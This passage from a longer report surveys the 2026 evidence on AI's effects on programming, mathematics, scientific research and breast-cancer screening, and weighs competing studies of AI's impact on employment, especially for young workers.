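GitHub similarly used AI to help rewrite the software that runs its coding agent, Copilot. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the company produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. It did this in 128 batches, with people reviewing the work, and kept releasing new versions throughout. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use, though that engineer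 had a team behind him. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) says that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before AI agents. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists further rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord. In these cases cheaper programming led companies to order more of it, which is one reason faster work need not mean fewer programmers.

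Students seem to expect fewer jobs. Business Standard reported in October 2026 that undergraduate enrolment in American computer and information science programmes had fallen by more than 12 percent in a year and by 18 percent in two. These figures imply that the first year's fall was at most about 7 percent, so the decline is speeding up. Graduate enrolment fell by 27 percent over the two years. Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6 percent, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026), so a general decline in college attendance doesn't explain the undergraduate figures.

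The decline may have causes other than AI. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) also names the cost of study and new limits on federal loans to graduate students, which may account for part of the steeper graduate decline. The field was also coming down from a boom in which colleges had built very large departments, as MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026) describes. Enrolment also reflects students' beliefs about jobs four years ahead, which could be wrong.

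### Mathematics

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, and the company's model Claude completed a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis after about six weeks. It implies the ordinary Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. Only a month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had estimated that people and AI would prove it together around 2050, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), a Chinese article about young mathematicians losing heart.

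The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The computer has confirmed that the proof is correct, but people don't yet understand how it works. Mathematicians at the University of Waterloo and elsewhere have begun writing a readable guide. AI now also produces more ordinary results. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) says that a model can generate a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

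In October 2026, three doctoral students at MIT published a survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from about 60 institutions. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports how those who described their use of AI had used it:

| Use of AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Searching the literature | 85% |
| Finding errors | 68% |
| Proving particular results | 54% |
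| Writing complete proofs | 13% |

The last figure is low for a field in which AI was already solving famous problems. Reluctance may partly explain it, since about 55 percent said they disliked using AI in their research and 31 percent liked it. Many use it anyway because they fear falling behind. DeepTech reports that about 17 percent of the 268 pay $200 a month for the most expensive ChatGPT subscription.

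*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) reports survey responses in which almost 70 percent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous few months, while only 9 percent had become more likely. About 76 percent expected AI to make permanent posts harder to get. One respondent's reason was that a postdoctoral researcher costs a university $40,000 a year, while $2,000 would buy a professor plenty of AI computing.

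Some senior mathematicians have suggested that people could specialise in explaining the proofs that machines find. More than half of the respondents said they would leave if that became the job. Some respondents already do a version of it, because professors send them AI-written proofs to check. Others say their supervisors tell them to ask an AI when they bring them a problem. If that becomes common, students will get less of the practice that teaches mathematicians to judge a problem.

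These are expectations, and although 81 percent of respondents had considered changing their plans, only 8 percent had decided to. People chose whether to take part, so worried people may be overrepresented. But the survey came before the Riemann proof, and the answers might be gloomier now.

Universities also employ mathematicians to teach, and DeepTech thinks the demand for teaching will protect jobs for a few years. Deciding whom to appoint is a harder problem. The German mathematician Moritz Kaßmann said that until late August, being first to prove a theorem was still the central standard for hiring and promotion. Etingof and Gerovitch propose giving more weight to talks, discussion and oral examinations, in which candidates must show that they understand the work.

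### Science

Computers can check proofs and programs automatically, but most scientific ideas need an experiment. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, records of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Nearly half of those surveyed use AI every day. On average they reported saving almost 7 hours a week, and they spent most of that time on more research.

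About 41 percent of respondents said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Suppose a laboratory thinks of 12 experiments a month and can run 10. If AI helps it think of 20, it still runs 10, and the backlog grows by 10 a month instead of 2. It may choose better experiments from the longer list, but Codreanu and colleagues found a tendency towards safer questions. Researchers also spend a good deal of time checking what the AI produces.

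Codreanu said in Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the parts of research that AI may still do poorly continue to hold back discovery. Hall's Scientific American article on the same study, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also reports that AI helps less in the laboratory.

Records from two other companies are consistent with this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages. After about a third of their requests, the scientists asked for clarification, checks or changes, and they did so more often when the work needed more expertise. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) examined about 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Its main finding, according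 to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use AI most where it already works well, and not on the problems they call hardest.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all sell the products they studied, and the scientists estimated the 7 hours themselves. People can easily misjudge how long a task would have taken without help. The backlog finding is more believable because it is awkward for a company that sells AI.

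None of these studies shows that laboratories employ fewer scientists. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports that the number of new full-time graduate students in American science, engineering and health programmes fell by about 10 percent between 2024 and 2025. The figure comes from a National Science Foundation survey, which doesn't attribute the drop to AI. Most of the mathematical and scientific results of 2026 came after the drop, so they can't have caused it.

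### Radiology

Researchers have tested AI more rigorously in breast screening than in most professional work. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A trial there randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either this standard procedure or one in which an AI first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, one radiologist read most of the mammograms and two read the riskiest, with suspicious areas marked by the AI. This group required 61,248 readings, 44 percent fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group.

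In January 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported the final results in The Lancet. The measure was sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches before they show up some other way:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + cancers diagnosed between screenings)

| | Found at screening | Diagnosed between screenings | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 338 | 82 | 80.5% |
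| Two radiologists | 262 | 93 | 73.8% |

The AI procedure did not increase false alarms, and it found 76 more cancers at screening. But the number diagnosed between screenings fell by only 11, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Some of the remaining 65 may be cancers that would have appeared years later, or would never have done any harm. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two for most images, but not yet that more women survive.

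The AI took over second readings, and a radiologist still looked at every image. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading for AI to replace. Radiologists also spent only 36 percent of their time reading images in a study of three hospitals cited by Deena Mousa in Works in Progress in September 2025. If AI cut all of that reading by 44 percent, it would free about 16 percent of their working time.

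In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Mousa reports that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training positions in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48 percent more than in 2015. These figures show that the number of scans and radiologists' other work have so far mattered more to demand for radiologists than the time AI saves. They don't prove that AI raised that demand, because an ageing population also needs more scans.

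### How far each profession has changed

None of the four professions is mostly automated, and employers in all four still hire people. Individual tasks have been automated more than the professions as a whole.

| Profession | Task that has moved furthest | The profession as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Rewriting a program in another language, mostly automated in the best cases | Changed, with far fewer students entering |
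| Mathematics | Proving a stated theorem, mostly automated in a few major projects | Changed, with many young researchers thinking of leaving |
| Science | Reading, coding and drafting, changed | Changed, mainly outside the laboratory |
| Radiology | Second reading of low-risk mammograms, replaced in one trial | Changed slightly, with training posts at a record |

Programming is closest to the second strength. If every software project went like Sumner's port, machines would do most of the profession's tasks while a few people designed the process and checked the results. Mathematics could reach that point as quickly in research, but not in teaching.

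Professions seem to change faster where AI's work can be checked quickly. A test suite or a proof checker gives results almost at once, whereas the Swedish researchers had to wait about two years to learn which cancers screening had missed. Legal responsibility also explains part of the difference, since a hospital is liable for a missed cancer in a way that a software company rarely is for a crash. This pattern is plausible, but four cases are too few to confirm it.

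### Employment across the economy

A few professions can't show what is happening to employment in general. Four research efforts have tried to measure that, and they appear to disagree.

The most worrying result comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, in which Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford studied payroll records for millions of American workers. They grouped occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks AI could do. In the November 2025 version, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by 16 percent relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations held steady.

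A fall in employment measured relative to other jobs can be larger than the actual fall. If the number of young staff at a firm fell from 100 to 88 in jobs exposed to AI and rose from 100 to 105 in other jobs, the relative fall would be 16 percent (1 − 88 ÷ 105), but the actual fall would be 12 percent. Among young software developers, the actual fall from the peak in late 2022 was nearly 20 percent.

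Critics mainly object to the timing. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired too many people during the pandemic began to cut back just as ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the pattern remains when they leave out technology firms and computing jobs. This makes AI a more likely cause, but the study has no group of firms that AI didn't reach, so it can't rule out other causes.

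*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, a 2025 paper by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that chatbots had an average effect close to zero on pay and hours in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including accounting and software development. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers, linked their answers to official records of both, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after the chatbots arrived. The data ruled out effects larger than 1 percent.

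Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour Danish work week. Such a small saving is unlikely to eliminate many jobs. The main weakness of the surveys is that they date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots mostly answered questions and drafted text. The scientists surveyed in 2026 reported saving about seven times as much.

The Yale Budget Lab, a research centre at Yale University, looks at the whole American workforce. In an October 2025 report, Martha Gimbel and colleagues used the government's monthly household survey to calculate how much the mix of occupations had changed since ChatGPT appeared:

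change in the mix = ½ × the sum of the changes in every occupation's share of workers, ignoring plus and minus signs

Change in the mix of occupations can be measured by the share of workers who would have to switch occupation to restore the old mix. If clerks fall from 10 to 8 percent of workers and carers rise from 5 to 7 percent, that share is 2 percent. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix changed only about 1 percentage point more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and part of that change had begun before the release.

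This measure can miss damage to a small group. Suppose that young people in highly exposed occupations make up 2 percent of all workers and their number falls by 16 percent. The mix changes by only about 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to see in a household survey. So the Yale and Stanford results can both be right. The measure also misses any change within an occupation. For example, a programmer who now supervises 64 copies of Claude still counts as a programmer.

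Anthropic's Economic Index measures AI use, not employment, by matching conversations with Claude to an official American list of the tasks in each occupation. The January 2026 edition found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of occupations, up from 36 percent a year earlier. This shows that people use Claude in many occupations, but not how common its use is within each one, since a task can count even if only a small fraction of the people in that occupation use Claude for it. The index also covers only one company's customers, many of whom are programmers.

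In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic combined these records with employment data. They found no general rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers. But people aged 22 to 25 had become about 14 percent less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant. This agrees with the Stanford study and suggests that firms are reducing hiring more than they are laying people off.

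All these figures predate the models of summer and autumn 2026. They are strong evidence that AI had not replaced workers on a wide scale before then, and moderately good evidence that some professions had become harder for young people to enter.

### What a learner on the job might change

The systems in these cases learned little from their work. When Sumner's copies of Claude made a mistake, he corrected their instructions, but their weights didn't change. That may help explain why experienced workers have so far done better than beginners. A new graduate mainly offers a firm knowledge from courses and books, much of which is in the models' training data. Someone with ten years in the firm also knows its customers, its old software and what went wrong last time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

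A system that learned on the job could acquire some of that second kind of knowledge, so the record so far is weak evidence that older workers are safe. It could also weaken the case for hiring beginners. Firms put up with a junior's mistakes partly because the junior will improve with experience, which current AI systems mostly don't. If an AI system did improve this way, and every copy gained what one learned, juniors would lose that advantage.

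Some of the obstacles to change would remain. An AI that learned how a laboratory works would not make its cell cultures grow faster, and a cancer that screening missed may still take two years to appear. The AI could choose better experiments and waste fewer, which would shorten the backlog that Codreanu and colleagues found but not remove it. Universities would still have to decide, based on money and teaching, whether to keep paying young mathematicians, and an AI that learned better would make that decision more urgent.

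AI developers have also given these four professions more data and attention than most others. Programming and mathematics offered millions of problems with checkable answers, and radiology had large collections of images with known outcomes. An AI that keeps learning new skills would make the most difference in work that has neither, such as running a small charity's accounts or adjusting maritime insurance claims. Present systems have had less effect on such work, so their record is least useful for predicting what would happen in the professions where this AI would differ most from existing tools.
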